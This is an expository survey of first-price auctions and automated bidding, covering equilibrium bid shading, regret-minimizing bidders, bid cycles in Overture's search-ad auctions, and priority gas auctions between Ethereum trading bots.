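# Automated bidding in first-price auctions: price instability and misallocation

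## How first-price auctions work and what can go wrong in them

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the losers pay nothing. In the sealed form, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. Governments use the format to sell mineral rights on public land. Buyers awarding construction and other contracts use it in reverse, so the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. Online platforms use it to sell advertising space, in auctions so frequent that software does the bidding.

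When software revises its bids round after round, the price can swing even though nothing about the item has changed, and the item can go to a bidder who values it less than a rival does. These problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

### Why nobody bids full value

A bidder's value is the most it would be willing to pay for the item. In the basic model each bidder knows its own value and not the values of its rivals. A bidder with value v who bids b can expect to earn

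expected payoff = (v − b) × (probability that b wins).

A bidder whose bid b equals its value v earns nothing, whether it wins or loses. A lower bid earns a profit of v − b if it wins, but it wins less often. Bidding below value to earn that profit is called bid shading, and the bidder must decide how far to shade. In *A Survey of Auction Theory*, Klemperer (2004) describes the tradeoff in raising a bid slightly. The bidder wins more auctions, each worth v − b, but also pays the increase in every auction it would have won anyway. The best bid is the one at which this gain and cost are equal.

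Where that point lies depends on how rivals bid, and their best bids depend in turn on everyone else's. Economists deal with this circle by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by changing its own alone. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, the founding paper of auction theory, worked out the simplest case. There are n bidders, their values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each bidder cares only about its expected profit. The only equilibrium is for everyone to bid

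b = (n − 1)v / n.

With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value. If one bidder has a value of 0.8 and its rival follows this rule, the rival's bids fall evenly between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b (up to 0.5) wins with probability 2b. Bidding 0.3 earns 0.30 on average, bidding 0.4 earns 0.32, and bidding 0.5 always wins but earns only 0.30. The best bid is therefore 0.4, half the bidder's value, and the same arithmetic holds for the rival. Bidders shade their bids less when there are more of them. Five bidders each bid 80% of their value, and ten each bid 90%.

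Values need not be uniform. If F(v) is the probability that a given rival's value lies below v, the equilibrium bid is

b(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ ds / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹,

a formula that *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* (2026) credits to Vickrey and to a 1981 paper by Riley and Samuelson. The fraction on the right is the amount of shading. For uniform values F(v) = v, and it comes to v/n, which gives back the simpler rule. The formula also has a plain reading: bid what the strongest rival would be worth on average, supposing that every rival is worth less than you. A single rival whose value lies somewhere below 0.8 is worth 0.4 on average, and 0.4 is the bid in the example.

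To apply the formula, a bidder has to know how many rivals it faces and how their values are distributed. Bidding software in a live market usually has to estimate both from past results while its rivals do the same.

### The second-price rule

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins, so its best strategy is to bid its value, whatever the others do. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. Bidding 9 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 9 and 10. If that rival bid is 9.5, the bidder loses an item it could have won at a profit of 0.5. Bidding 11 instead of 10 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 11. If that rival bid is 10.5, the bidder wins at a loss of 0.5.

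Vickrey saw a practical advantage in the second-price rule because bidders need to appraise only the item, while under the first-price rule they must also appraise the whole market. The second-price rule's drawback is that the winner has to trust the seller's report of the second-highest bid. Vickrey worried that a seller's accomplice could slip in a late bid just under the top one, so he suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the bids. A first-price winner has nothing to verify because it pays its own bid.

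In the uniform case, sellers earn the same on average under the first-price and second-price rules, (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 with two bidders. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, and its owner bids half of it in a first-price auction, so the price averages 1/3. In a second-price auction the price is the lower value, which also averages 1/3. Klemperer shows that this equality holds much more widely, provided that bidders are risk-neutral and their values are independent and come from the same distribution.

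Vickrey calculated that prices vary more in an ascending auction, which ends at the same price as a second-price auction, than in a first-price auction. With n bidders, the variance is 2n/(n − 1) times as large, or four times as large with two bidders. So first-price auctions produce steadier prices when similar bidders play the equilibrium. Instability in first-price markets must therefore come from differences among the bidders or from the way they revise their bids.

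### Price and allocation are separate matters

Suppose bidder A values an item at 10 and bidder B values it at 8. The table shows what happens when they shade their bids by different amounts. Allocative efficiency is the winner's value as a share of the highest value among the bidders.

| Shading | A bids | B bids | Winner | Price | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both by 30% | 7 | 5.6 | A | 7 | 100% |
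| A by 30%, B by 10% | 7 | 7.2 | B | 7.2 | 80% |
| Both by 10% | 9 | 7.2 | A | 9 | 100% |

When both shade by 30%, the seller receives 7 and A keeps a profit of 3, for a total of 10. Heavy shading has moved money from the seller to A without reducing the total value. When only A shades by 30%, the seller receives 7.2 and B keeps 0.8, for a total of 8. The other 2, a fifth of the value on offer, is lost. The price is also slightly higher than in the top row, so a seller who looked only at revenue would see this as an improvement.

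Volatility and misallocation need to be measured separately over many rounds because either can occur without the other. In the same example, if A and B alternate in step between shading their bids by 30% and by 10%, the price jumps between 7 and 9. A still wins every time, so the market is volatile but fully efficient. If A instead always bids 7 and B always bids 7.2, the price never changes, but B wins and a fifth of the value is lost in every round.

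B can have a good reason for its smaller discount. A bidder whose values tend to be lower than its rivals' wins less often, so raising its bid seldom means paying more in an auction it would have won anyway. For this reason, Klemperer explains, weaker bidders bid closer to their values, and the first-price rule favors them. A weaker bidder can therefore win the item even when a stronger rival values it more.

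In an example from Vickrey, one bidder's value can be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the other's is publicly known to be exactly 0.8. The bidder with the known value cannot settle on a single bid, because the rival would bid just above it whenever that was profitable, and the first bidder would then want to change. In equilibrium, the bidder with the known value has to bid at random between 0.4 and 0.64. A rival with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.62, so it sometimes loses to a bidder who values the item at only 0.8. The price is therefore unpredictable and the wrong bidder sometimes wins, even in a single round in which neither bidder makes an error.

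Vickrey guessed from such cases that first-price bidding should come close to the efficient result when bidders are alike and sophisticated, and do worse when they differ a good deal or fail to find the equilibrium. Later work has largely confirmed this. The modern version, as Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) state it in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, is that equilibrium is fully efficient when bidders' values come from the same distribution, but generally not when the distributions differ. The price of anarchy, defined as the worst possible equilibrium welfare as a fraction of the best achievable, bounds the welfare lost in equilibrium.

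### What repetition adds

So far this section has described a single auction, but automated bidders take part in very long series of them. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes how an advertiser gives the software a goal, such as getting as many clicks as possible, and limits, such as a daily budget. The software turns these into a bid for each auction and adjusts as results come in. Its rivals' software is adjusting too, so the competing bids each bidder faces change partly in response to its own.

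After many rounds, suppose A and B each have a good idea of the other's value. In the equilibrium of the single auction, B bids 8 or slightly less, and A bids just enough to beat it. A wins at a price of about 8, which is also the second-price result. But B has no strong reason to keep bidding 8, since it would also lose at 5. If B drops to 5, A can save money by dropping to just above 5, and B can then profitably outbid A. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) found chases of this kind throughout the records of Overture, an early seller of search advertising.

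Much bidding software works by keeping regret low. Regret is how much more a bidder would have earned over past rounds with the best single fixed bid. Say A bids 7 in three rounds, and the highest rival bids are 4, 6 and 9. A wins twice and earns 6. A fixed bid just above 6 would also have won twice and earned almost 8, so A's regret is about 2. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Regret is a limited measure in auctions because it takes the rivals' past bids as given and ignores how they would have reacted to a different bid.

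Bidders can have no regret without being in equilibrium. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example with two bidders who both value the item at 1. In each round they submit the same bid, and a random draw decides who wins. The bid is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each in a quarter of the rounds. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per round. A fixed bid just above 0.73 would win every round but earn slightly less, 0.27, and no other fixed bid would do better, so neither bidder has any regret. Yet the price jumps among four levels and averages about 0.46, less than half of what the seller would receive in equilibrium. The allocation is always efficient because the bidders' values are equal.

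Economists call such a pattern a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because a bidder that knew which of the four bids was coming next would gain by bidding slightly more. When no-regret algorithms play each other, their play always approaches some pattern in this class. When the bidders' values differ, the class also includes patterns in which the lower-value bidder sometimes wins.

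How much this matters in practice depends on the algorithm. Kolumbus and Nisan could guarantee any given pattern only by assuming software that follows a prearranged schedule of bids. With a standard learning method, their simulated bidders reached the second-price result, though very slowly when the two values were equal. Theory does not guarantee such convergence in general, and *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that learning in games can cycle, turn chaotic or end in different places depending on where it starts. For first-price auctions, however, Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026) prove in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* that when the two highest-value bidders keep shifting towards bids that would have earned them more, average prices and welfare come close to the second-price result. Prices in individual rounds may still move.

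What bidders see between rounds also matters. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) reports simulations that ran until bids settled, cycled back to an earlier set of bids, or reached a maximum number of rounds. With one type of feedback, based on an extension of second-price pricing to several ad slots, bids usually settled, but they cycled in over 8% of the auctions with three bidders. Cycling was much rarer with more bidders. Allocations were less efficient when bids cycled.

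### Where the evidence comes from

In search advertising, firms bid for places beside the results for a keyword, and Overture's records from 2002 and 2003 show individual bids changing within minutes. In display advertising, publishers sell space on websites and in apps one viewing at a time, and first-price auctions have been common since Google's ad exchange adopted them in 2019. On blockchains, users and trading bots offer fees to get their transactions into the next block or ahead of someone else's. In a newer market, AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt. Trivedi and colleagues define an agent's value as its expected reward for the answer minus the cost of producing it.

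A researcher can measure price movements directly from a log of bids in these markets, but not misallocation, because the log doesn't record what the item was worth to each bidder. Edelman and Ostrovsky, for instance, had to treat each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, although that bid is only a lower bound on the value. In a simulation, the researcher sets the values and can check whether the bidder with the highest value won.

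## Bid cycles when rivals outbid each other by a cent

Overture ran a separate auction for each search keyword, and the auctions never closed. Advertisers could see one another's bids and change their own at any time. The highest bid took the top slot beside the search results, the second-highest took the slot below, and so on. Under the original rules, an advertiser paid its current bid each time a user clicked its ad. An advertiser leading by ten cents could therefore save nine cents a click by lowering its bid and still keep its lead, while an advertiser trailing by one cent could take the lead by raising its bid two cents.

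### The climb, the drop and the restart

Edelman and Ostrovsky give an example with two advertisers and a minimum bid of $0.05. A click is worth $0.80 to advertiser A and $0.60 to advertiser B.

1. B bids $0.60. A bids $0.61 and takes the top slot.
2. B would lose money on every click if it bid more. It is now paying $0.60 for the second slot, which a bid of $0.05 would also hold, so it drops to $0.05.
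3. A is now paying $0.61 for a slot that $0.06 would hold, so it drops to $0.06.
4. The top slot is cheap again. B bids $0.07, A bids $0.08, and the two raise each other in pennies. Some fifty bids later A is back at about $0.61, B drops to the minimum, and the cycle restarts.

The price swings between about 6 and 61 cents although neither advertiser's value has changed. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024) explain in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction* why no pair of bids can last. If the bids are equal, one bidder gains by adding a cent or by dropping to the minimum. If they are unequal, the lower bidder should drop to the minimum, and the higher bidder should then drop to just above that. The lower bidder should then outbid the higher one.

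Software could run this routine without supervision. In Edelman and Ostrovsky's account, an advertiser told Overture's "autobid" system the most it would pay for a click, and the system raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest slot it could within that limit. The system also lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing the slot. If the leader was paying $0.80 and the next bid was $0.60, it cut the leader's bid to $0.61.

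When two advertisers on the same keyword both used automated bidding software, their bids rose slowly and then fell suddenly, in a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky plot an example from 18 July 2002. The two bids climbed in turn until they reached one advertiser's limit. That advertiser's bid then fell to a cent above the third-place bid, the rival's bid followed it down, and the climb began again. The pattern continued all week, and Edelman and Ostrovsky found it for most keywords and most of the year they studied.

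*Bidding for Sponsored Link Advertisements at Internet Search Engines* (Edelman, 2006) includes a bid log for the same keyword. At 6:30 a.m. on 17 June 2002, four bidders had bids between $5.91 and $5.96. They outbid one another by a cent or two at a time until 11:45 p.m., when the top bid reached $10.02. One bidder then dropped to $5.12, and another moved to $5.13 within the same 15 minutes.

### What a cycle costs

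To see what a cycle does to revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky simplify to a single slot. They assume that the price climbs from the minimum bid to the lower of the two values, V_b, and spends equal time at each step. With the numbers above, the average revenue per click is

(V_b + minimum bid) / 2 = (0.60 + 0.05) / 2 = $0.325.

Under a second-price rule, if both advertisers bid their values, A wins every click and pays $0.60.

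The cycle also misallocates clicks. If each advertiser leads half the time, the average click is worth $0.70 to the advertiser that gets it. It would be worth $0.80 if A always won, so 12.5% of the value is lost.

| | Seller receives | Advertisers keep | Total value per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid cycle | $0.325 | $0.375 | $0.70 |
| Second-price rule | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

The seller earns $0.275 less per click in the cycle. Of that, $0.175 goes to the advertisers and only $0.10 goes to no one. The size of the price swing does not determine how much value is lost. If a click were worth $0.61 to A, the price would swing just as far, but the loss of value would be under 1%.

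The 12.5% figure depends heavily on having only one slot. With two slots, the advertiser that loses the top slot still gets clicks from the second. Edelman and Ostrovsky rely on an industry report in which the second slot gets 77.7% as many clicks as the first. At that ratio, if A and B swap places half the time, the swaps waste less than 2% of the total value.

The figure also depends on the two advertisers reacting equally fast. If B answers every bid immediately while A takes hours, B leads for most of the climb, and the loss in the single-slot case approaches 25%. If A is the fast one, the loss is close to zero.

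### A year of Overture's bids

To estimate what cycling cost in practice, Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained the bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003, among which Edelman counted 10,475 bidders and 18,634,347 bids. They compared Overture's revenue with what it might have earned under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which extends the second-price rule to several slots. VCG charges each advertiser the value that the others lose because it takes part, so in a one-off auction no advertiser can do better than bid its true value.

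They used each advertiser's highest bid of the week in place of its unknown value, assuming that nobody bids above value. A week seemed long enough to catch the peak of a cycle and short enough for values not to change much. They also assumed that all ads for a keyword were equally likely to attract clicks in the same slot, and that ads below tenth place attracted none. Because they had no data on searches or clicks, they could estimate only the ratio of VCG revenue to actual revenue.

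| Ratio of VCG revenue to actual revenue | All keywords | Popular keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Average | 0.66 | 1.07 |

VCG would have raised revenue by about 7% on popular keywords, those with at least ten bidders on average, but it would have cut revenue across all keywords by about a third. Popular keywords cannot have made up much more than a ninth of the total, because at least 90% of their ratios were 0.95 or higher, while only 10% of all ratios exceeded 0.92.

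Much of the gap between the two groups comes from how VCG sets prices. Suppose A and B are the only bidders for two slots that receive 100 and 77.7 clicks. Without A, B would move up and gain 22.3 clicks worth $0.60 each, so A pays $13.38, or about 13 cents a click. B pays nothing because it displaces nobody. In the bid cycle, the leader pays about 33 cents a click on average, and the other advertiser also pays.

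If a third advertiser, C, values a click at $0.55 but has no slot, B pays $42.74 for keeping C out of the second slot, and A pays $56.12 for pushing both B and C down a place. VCG revenue rises more than sevenfold, from about $13 to $99. C's competition would also raise first-price bids, but by much less. VCG therefore earns little when there are fewer bidders than slots and a lot when bidders outnumber slots. Edelman and Ostrovsky thought popular keywords were the better guide to the future because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

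Edelman and Ostrovsky's method of inferring values probably widens the gap further. When ten advertisers compete, an advertiser's highest bid of the week may come close to its true limit. With only three, an advertiser may hold a good slot all week with a bid far below its limit, which makes the estimate of VCG revenue too low. Edelman and Ostrovsky call all their ratios lower bounds for this reason. The average of 0.66 therefore doesn't establish that VCG would have earned less on ordinary keywords.

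The ratios may not be true lower bounds, however. Börgers, Cox and colleagues (2008), in *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions*, studied bids on five keywords at Overture in the spring of 2004, when it used second-price rules. Some frequent bidders for the top slots made bids that did not fit one fixed set of values throughout. Their bids fitted such a set for only 1.34 days at a time on average. If values really change that fast, a weekly maximum reflects the moment when a click was worth most to each advertiser and can overstate what a click is usually worth to it. But the test assumes that every new bid was the best reply to the others at that moment, so strategic cycling could also look like changing values.

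A more basic problem is that the auction was only partly first-price for most of the year. On 26 June 2002 Overture launched a new bidding system. According to the ClickZ trade-press article *Google and Overture*, advertisers had always paid their exact bids until then. Now they could name a maximum and pay one cent more than the next advertiser's maximum. Using the same data, Yuan found in *Comparing Different Yahoo Sponsored Search Auctions* that about 70% of bidders switched almost at once.

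So only the first eleven days of the data come from a pure first-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky allowed for the change by computing every bidder's actual payment as one cent above the next bid. This understates revenue from the roughly 30% of bidders who still paid their full bids, and so overstates the ratio. The estimated gain is only 7%, so this error could matter. The data show that bids cycled on a large scale, but they can't show how much revenue a pure first-price rule would have lost.

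### Why bidders who look ahead can still cycle

In the penny-by-penny example, B keeps starting bidding wars that it is bound to lose, which might look like a mistake. Zhang and Feng (2011), in *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, asked whether cycles would survive if both bidders looked ahead. In their model, two advertisers compete for two slots, and A values a click more than B does. They take turns, with one allowed to change its bid each period, and both earn profits every period from their current slots. Each reacts only to the rival's latest bid and cares about all future profits, though less about distant ones.

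Zhang and Feng prove that a pair of strategies with two thresholds forms an equilibrium when bids can move in small enough steps. The lower threshold is A's jumping point, the higher one is B's quitting point, and both are below B's value.

- A bids one cent more than B as long as B's bid is below the jumping point. Once B reaches it, A jumps straight to B's quitting point.
- B bids one cent more than A as long as A's bid is below the quitting point. Once A reaches it, B drops to the minimum bid.

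For example, if the jumping point is $0.30 and the quitting point is $0.45, A and B outbid each other by a cent, starting from the minimum of $0.05, until B bids $0.30. A then jumps to $0.45, B drops to $0.05, A drops to $0.06, and the cycle repeats.

B quits before the price reaches B's value because the second slot is also worth having. If B outbids A once more, it gets the top slot for one period at a high price. A then overtakes it, and B spends the next period in second place, still paying that high price. If B instead drops its bid to the minimum, it immediately gets the second slot at the minimum price, and the low prices of the next cycle begin sooner. B quits at the price where these two options are equally good.

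A jumps because the last one-cent raises are expensive and jumping lets A skip them. Each of those raises would win A the top slot for only one period before B took it back. By jumping, A pays more at once but keeps the top slot for two periods, because B responds by lowering its bid. After that, A can have the slot for a cent above the minimum. While the price is still low, A does better to keep raising its bid a cent at a time.

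While the bids climb, the two advertisers take turns holding the top bid, so the lower-value bidder leads about half the time. Neither could gain by changing its strategy alone. Volatile prices and misallocation can therefore persist even when both bidders understand the game perfectly.

If the two bidders have equal values, neither is the obvious one to drop first. Whoever does benefits the other, who then holds the top slot for two rounds. In equilibrium, each bidder therefore chooses randomly at the top of the climb between adding another cent and dropping to the minimum.

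Economists described cycles of this kind long before search advertising. Edgeworth argued that two competing sellers need not settle on a price equal to their cost. Each slightly undercuts the other to take its customers, until the price is too low to be worth undercutting. One then raises its price, the other follows, and the undercutting starts again. Maskin and Tirole modeled these cycles formally in 1988, and Noel later found them in Toronto's gasoline prices.

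Zhang and Feng adapted Maskin and Tirole's model, and the bid cycle is an inverted Edgeworth cycle. In an Edgeworth cycle, sellers undercut each other and then jump to a higher price, whereas here bidders outbid each other and then drop to a lower bid. In both cases, a tiny change in price captures a large prize, and each competitor can see its rival's price before moving. When bidders must choose simultaneously, no pair of bids is stable, so they bid randomly, as in Vickrey's example of the bidder with a known value.

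Cycles become harder to sustain as the gap between the two values grows. If A values clicks much more than B does, it can simply hold the top slot with a high bid. Zhang and Feng give a sufficient condition for this,

(v_A − v_B) × c₁ ≥ (v_A − r) × c₂,

where v_A and v_B are the values, c₁ and c₂ are the clicks in the first and second slots, and r is the minimum bid. The left side is A's profit from holding the top slot at a price equal to B's value. The right side is its profit from taking the second slot at the minimum bid. With B's value at $0.60, the minimum at $0.05 and the second slot at 77.7% of the clicks, A's value would have to be at least $2.52. A value of $0.80 is nowhere near enough.

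When there is only one slot, c₂ is zero and the condition always holds. Taken literally, this rules out the cycle behind the $0.325 calculation. But the condition compares only holding the top slot and giving it up. It omits the option of following B down after B has dropped, which restarts the cycle in Edelman and Ostrovsky's example. The $0.325 calculation is best read as an illustration of how a cycle lowers the average price. It does not show that two farsighted bidders would behave that way.

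Cycles also fade when the two slots attract nearly the same number of clicks. Neither bidder then has much reason to compete for the top slot, so both stay at the minimum bid. The price is steady but low in this case, whereas it can be steady and high when one bidder dominates.

Uncertainty about the ranking can stop cycles too. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz study a first-price auction that ranks ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which varies unpredictably from one user to the next. An extra cent then raises the chance of winning the top slot only slightly, instead of guaranteeing it. In their basic model, both advertisers value a click at $1, and the scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the second slot is 70% as visible as the first, both advertisers bid about 18 cents and neither can gain by changing its bid. As the scores become more predictable, this stable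 outcome exists under fewer conditions, and with no uncertainty it disappears.

### Cycles in the records, including under second-price rules

Zhang and Feng looked for cycles in two sets of bids. The first was the complete 2002 bid history for one keyword at Overture, which Yahoo! later bought. It included 1,800 bid changes by 49 bidders, seven of whom submitted more than 100 bids each. The second covered one keyword at Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, from April to July 2009. Baidu used second-price rules.

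Researchers fitted a statistical model that assigns each bid to either a rising or a collapsing phase, and estimated how often bidding switches between the two.

| | Yahoo! (first-price) | Baidu (second-price) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bids in the rising phase | 94% | 87% |
| Average run of rising bids | about 17 | about 7 |
| Average run of collapsing bids | about 1 | 1 |
| Estimated length of a cycle | 29 hours | 8 hours |

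The theory predicts long climbs and one-step collapses. The cycle lengths in hours are less reliable. Zhang and Feng multiplied the number of bids in a cycle by the median time between bids, which was 1.6 hours at Yahoo! and 1 hour at Baidu. Because some pauses were very long, the mean times were 4.8 and 3.6 hours, which would make the cycles about 85 and 28 hours long. Zhang and Feng also built two phases into their statistical model, so, as they acknowledge, it describes the cycles without testing the theory behind them. They studied only one keyword from each search engine, which isn't enough to show how common the pattern was. The evidence that cycles were widespread comes mainly from Edelman and Ostrovsky's 1,000 markets.

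The Baidu result is surprising, because under second-price rules a leader saves nothing by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. The cycle there comes from a tactic called bid jamming. The leader pays the runner-up's bid, so a bidder stuck in second place can raise the leader's costs for free by bidding one cent less than the leader. Zhang and Feng assume bidders do this whenever it costs them nothing. A high-value leader may then pay so much that it prefers to drop to the minimum bid and take the second slot cheaply. This reverses the order in the first-price cycle, where the lower-value bidder drops first.

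In their model, such a cycle is possible if the values differ by more than a cent but by less than

[c₁ / (c₁ − c₂)] × [(3δ − 1) / (1 − δ)] × 1 cent,

where δ is the weight that a bidder gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. With the second slot at 77.7% of the clicks and δ at 0.9, the limit is about 76 cents. More patient bidders can cycle across a wider gap. Zhang and Feng warn that this equilibrium is less robust than the first-price one, and other equilibria, including stable ones, may exist.

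Yuan's study of Overture's rule change also found that second-price rules did not make bids more stable. It compared bids shortly before and after 26 June 2002, on the assumption that nothing else changed suddenly on that date. Bidders who switched to the second-price option changed their bids about 36% more often, and the gap between their highest and lowest bids of the day widened by $1.31. Some of this may have come from bidders experimenting with an unfamiliar system, but Yuan thinks this is unlikely because Google had introduced similar rules two months earlier and serious advertisers used both platforms.

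Yuan also measured allocation by taking 500 random pairs of bidders and calculating how much of each day one ranked above the other. If higher-value bidders usually lead, a more efficient auction should make these rankings more lopsided, and they became more lopsided by about four percentage points. The allocation therefore seems to have improved slightly, even though bidding became more volatile.

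Edelman and Ostrovsky found signs of continued instability in 2005, when both Google and Yahoo! used rules based on the second-price auction. They recorded the ads for ten keywords about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April. The same site stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes on each search engine, but this time varied greatly by keyword. The travel site Travelocity held the top slot for "car rent" on Yahoo! throughout, while the median for the same phrase on Google was 14 minutes.

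They had no bid data for this period, so they could not confirm that the changes came from bid cycles. The median streak also overstates how unsettled the allocation was, because it counts a seven-minute interruption as heavily as a lead of many hours. In the stretch they print for "arthritis" on Google, a second site repeatedly took the top slot for seven minutes. The median streak there is 14 minutes, yet one site was on top 98% of the time. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo!, however, two sites shared the top slot, holding it for 58% and 42% of about three hours. Ranking data can therefore show frequent changes even when there is little misallocation.

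### How far software is to blame

Edelman and Ostrovsky thought that automated bidding made an unstable auction worse. Zhang and Feng doubted that automation could fully explain the bid cycles. They argued that software usually checks a keyword at fixed intervals, so the times between its bids should be multiples of some constant, but they found no such regularity. They added that an advertiser using software still has to choose a strategy for it to carry out. They also thought changes in demand or costs were an unlikely cause, since these would have to hit the competing advertisers one after another with great regularity.

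Their timing test is weaker than it looks, because software that responds whenever a rival moves would also leave irregular gaps. The dates are better evidence. Overture introduced its own automatic bidding on 26 June 2002, but Zhang and Feng's keyword was already cycling in the first two weeks of January, and the 17-hour climb in Edelman's log also predates the launch. This rules out Overture's own system, at least in the form launched that June, as the original cause of the cycles. It doesn't prove that people were bidding by hand, because some advertisers may already have been using other companies' software.

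That system may even have ended some bidding wars. In a July 2002 forum exchange about how it set prices (JayC and WebGuerrilla, 2002), the advertiser WebGuerrilla recalls earlier wars with a couple of competitors that usually reached $15 a click by the end of the day. Under the new option, an advertiser always paid one cent more than the next maximum below its own. If A and B had both used it with limits of $0.80 and $0.60, A would have paid $0.61 from the start. The sawtooth of 18 July therefore probably came from advertisers who still paid their full bids, or from outside software that kept changing the limits.

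Software clearly could change the speed of the cycles. Zhang and Feng's keyword had about five bid changes a day. The climb in Edelman's log took hundreds of bids in 17 hours, a pace that would be hard to keep up by hand. If software makes both rivals faster by the same factor, the price swings more often, but its average and the share of time that the lower-value bidder leads stay the same. If only one rival is fast, that rival holds the top slot for most of the climb, and the loss of value depends on whether it values the clicks more than the other does.

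## Bidding wars between bots for places in a blockchain block

Trading bots on a blockchain can outbid each other dozens of times in a few seconds. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, which add new transactions in batches called blocks. Every computer has to process every transaction, so the network limits the work in each block. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as processing payments, measures this work in units called gas. A simple transfer takes 21,000 gas.

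Until August 2021, anyone sending a transaction on Ethereum offered a price per unit of gas and, as in a first-price auction, paid that price for every unit used. The payment went to the miner who assembled the block, so miners usually took the highest offers first. Gas prices are quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

### How bots bid for first place

Most users only need their transactions to get into a block soon, but some trading bots need theirs to come first. Suppose one person on an exchange run by a blockchain program offers to sell a token for 2 ether, and another offers to buy it for 3. A bot can make both trades in a single transaction and keep 1 ether. The bot risks only the fee, because the whole transaction fails if either trade does. Once one bot has taken the offers, any later attempt fails.

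Pending transactions are public, so a bot can see a rival going after the same trade and resubmit its own transaction at a higher gas price. The new version has the same serial number as the old one, so only one of them can enter a block. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) named these contests priority gas auctions in *Flash Boys 2.0*.

The blockchain keeps no record of replaced bids, so Daian and colleagues had to observe them in transit. They ran a modified version of Ethereum's software on six computers around the world and collected about 708 million observations of bots' bids over nine months. They treated bids made close together in time as one auction, which may sometimes have merged unrelated contests.

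One of their examples dates from 15 November 2018, when someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. Filling that order was worth 0.79 ether, or about $267. The table shows some of the 85 bids that two bots made for the chance to fill it.

| Seconds elapsed | Bot A's bid (gwei) | Bot B's bid (gwei) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 | |
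| 1.624 | | 28.75 | |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 | | Wins the trade |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 | Enters the block but fails |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | | A's last bid |
| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 | B's last bid |

The most common Ethereum software relayed a replacement bid only if it was at least 12.5% above the sender's own previous bid, but it required no margin over a rival's bid. A's second bid was therefore 15% above its first but only 0.06 gwei above B's. A bid doubles after six minimum raises, so prices climb much faster than in the penny-by-penny cycles at Overture.

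A's winning transaction used 113,265 units of gas and cost about $5, leaving a profit of about $262. B's transaction also entered the block but failed early, and B still paid about $1.50 for the 33,547 units it used. The miner received less than $7 from the two bots.

The bots kept bidding because they did not know that the miner had already chosen the transactions for its block. At its last bid, A would have paid about 0.87 ether for a trade worth 0.79. This was not necessarily a mistake, because if a failed transaction used as much gas as B's did, losing at that price would have cost A about 0.26 ether, while winning would have cost it a net 0.08. When losers also pay, a bidder can have a reason to bid more than the item is worth to it, which it never has in an ordinary first-price auction.

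Across 138,948 trades of this kind, the median bot kept 65% of the revenue. This figure includes uncontested trades and leaves out server costs and the fees for failed attempts. When Daian and colleagues looked only at contested trades, they found that many earned the winner almost nothing, but that winners still kept most of the revenue on average.

In a sealed auction, the bots would have kept much less profit, because the trade was worth about the same to both and each would have bid just under its full value. In a priority gas auction, the next block arrived at an unpredictable time, after about 15 seconds on average. A bot leading with a low bid therefore had some chance of winning at that price, and neither bot gained by raising its bids quickly.

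Daian and colleagues show that taking turns can be an equilibrium. Each bot waits for its turn and makes the minimum raise. If one bids early or raises by more, the other responds with a bid so high that the trade becomes unprofitable. In the data, bids are 0.4 seconds apart and bots see them after a delay of 0.1 seconds. With this timing, cheating is unprofitable because the rival can usually punish it before the block arrives.

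Over time, the bots' typical raises converged on 12.5% and 15%. Daian and colleagues see this as a move towards imperfect cooperation. But the evidence is ambiguous, because a bot that simply beats every rival bid as cheaply as possible would also make minimum raises.

A bot that raises its bid on a fixed schedule, without looking at its rival's bids, can beat one that reacts to each bid. This can happen when the reacting bot takes longer to respond than the time between raises, because its rival has already bid again by the time it responds. The bots cut their delays substantially over the period of the study.

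These contests caused sharp price swings but probably little misallocation, since the trade was worth about the same to either bot. The waste came from spending on speed and from failed transactions. B's failed attempt used more gas than a simple transfer, so it could have kept another user's payment out of a full block. This would tend to raise other users' fees, but Daian and colleagues did not measure the effect. They found trades of this kind in fewer than 4% of blocks.

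### A base fee that adjusts after every block

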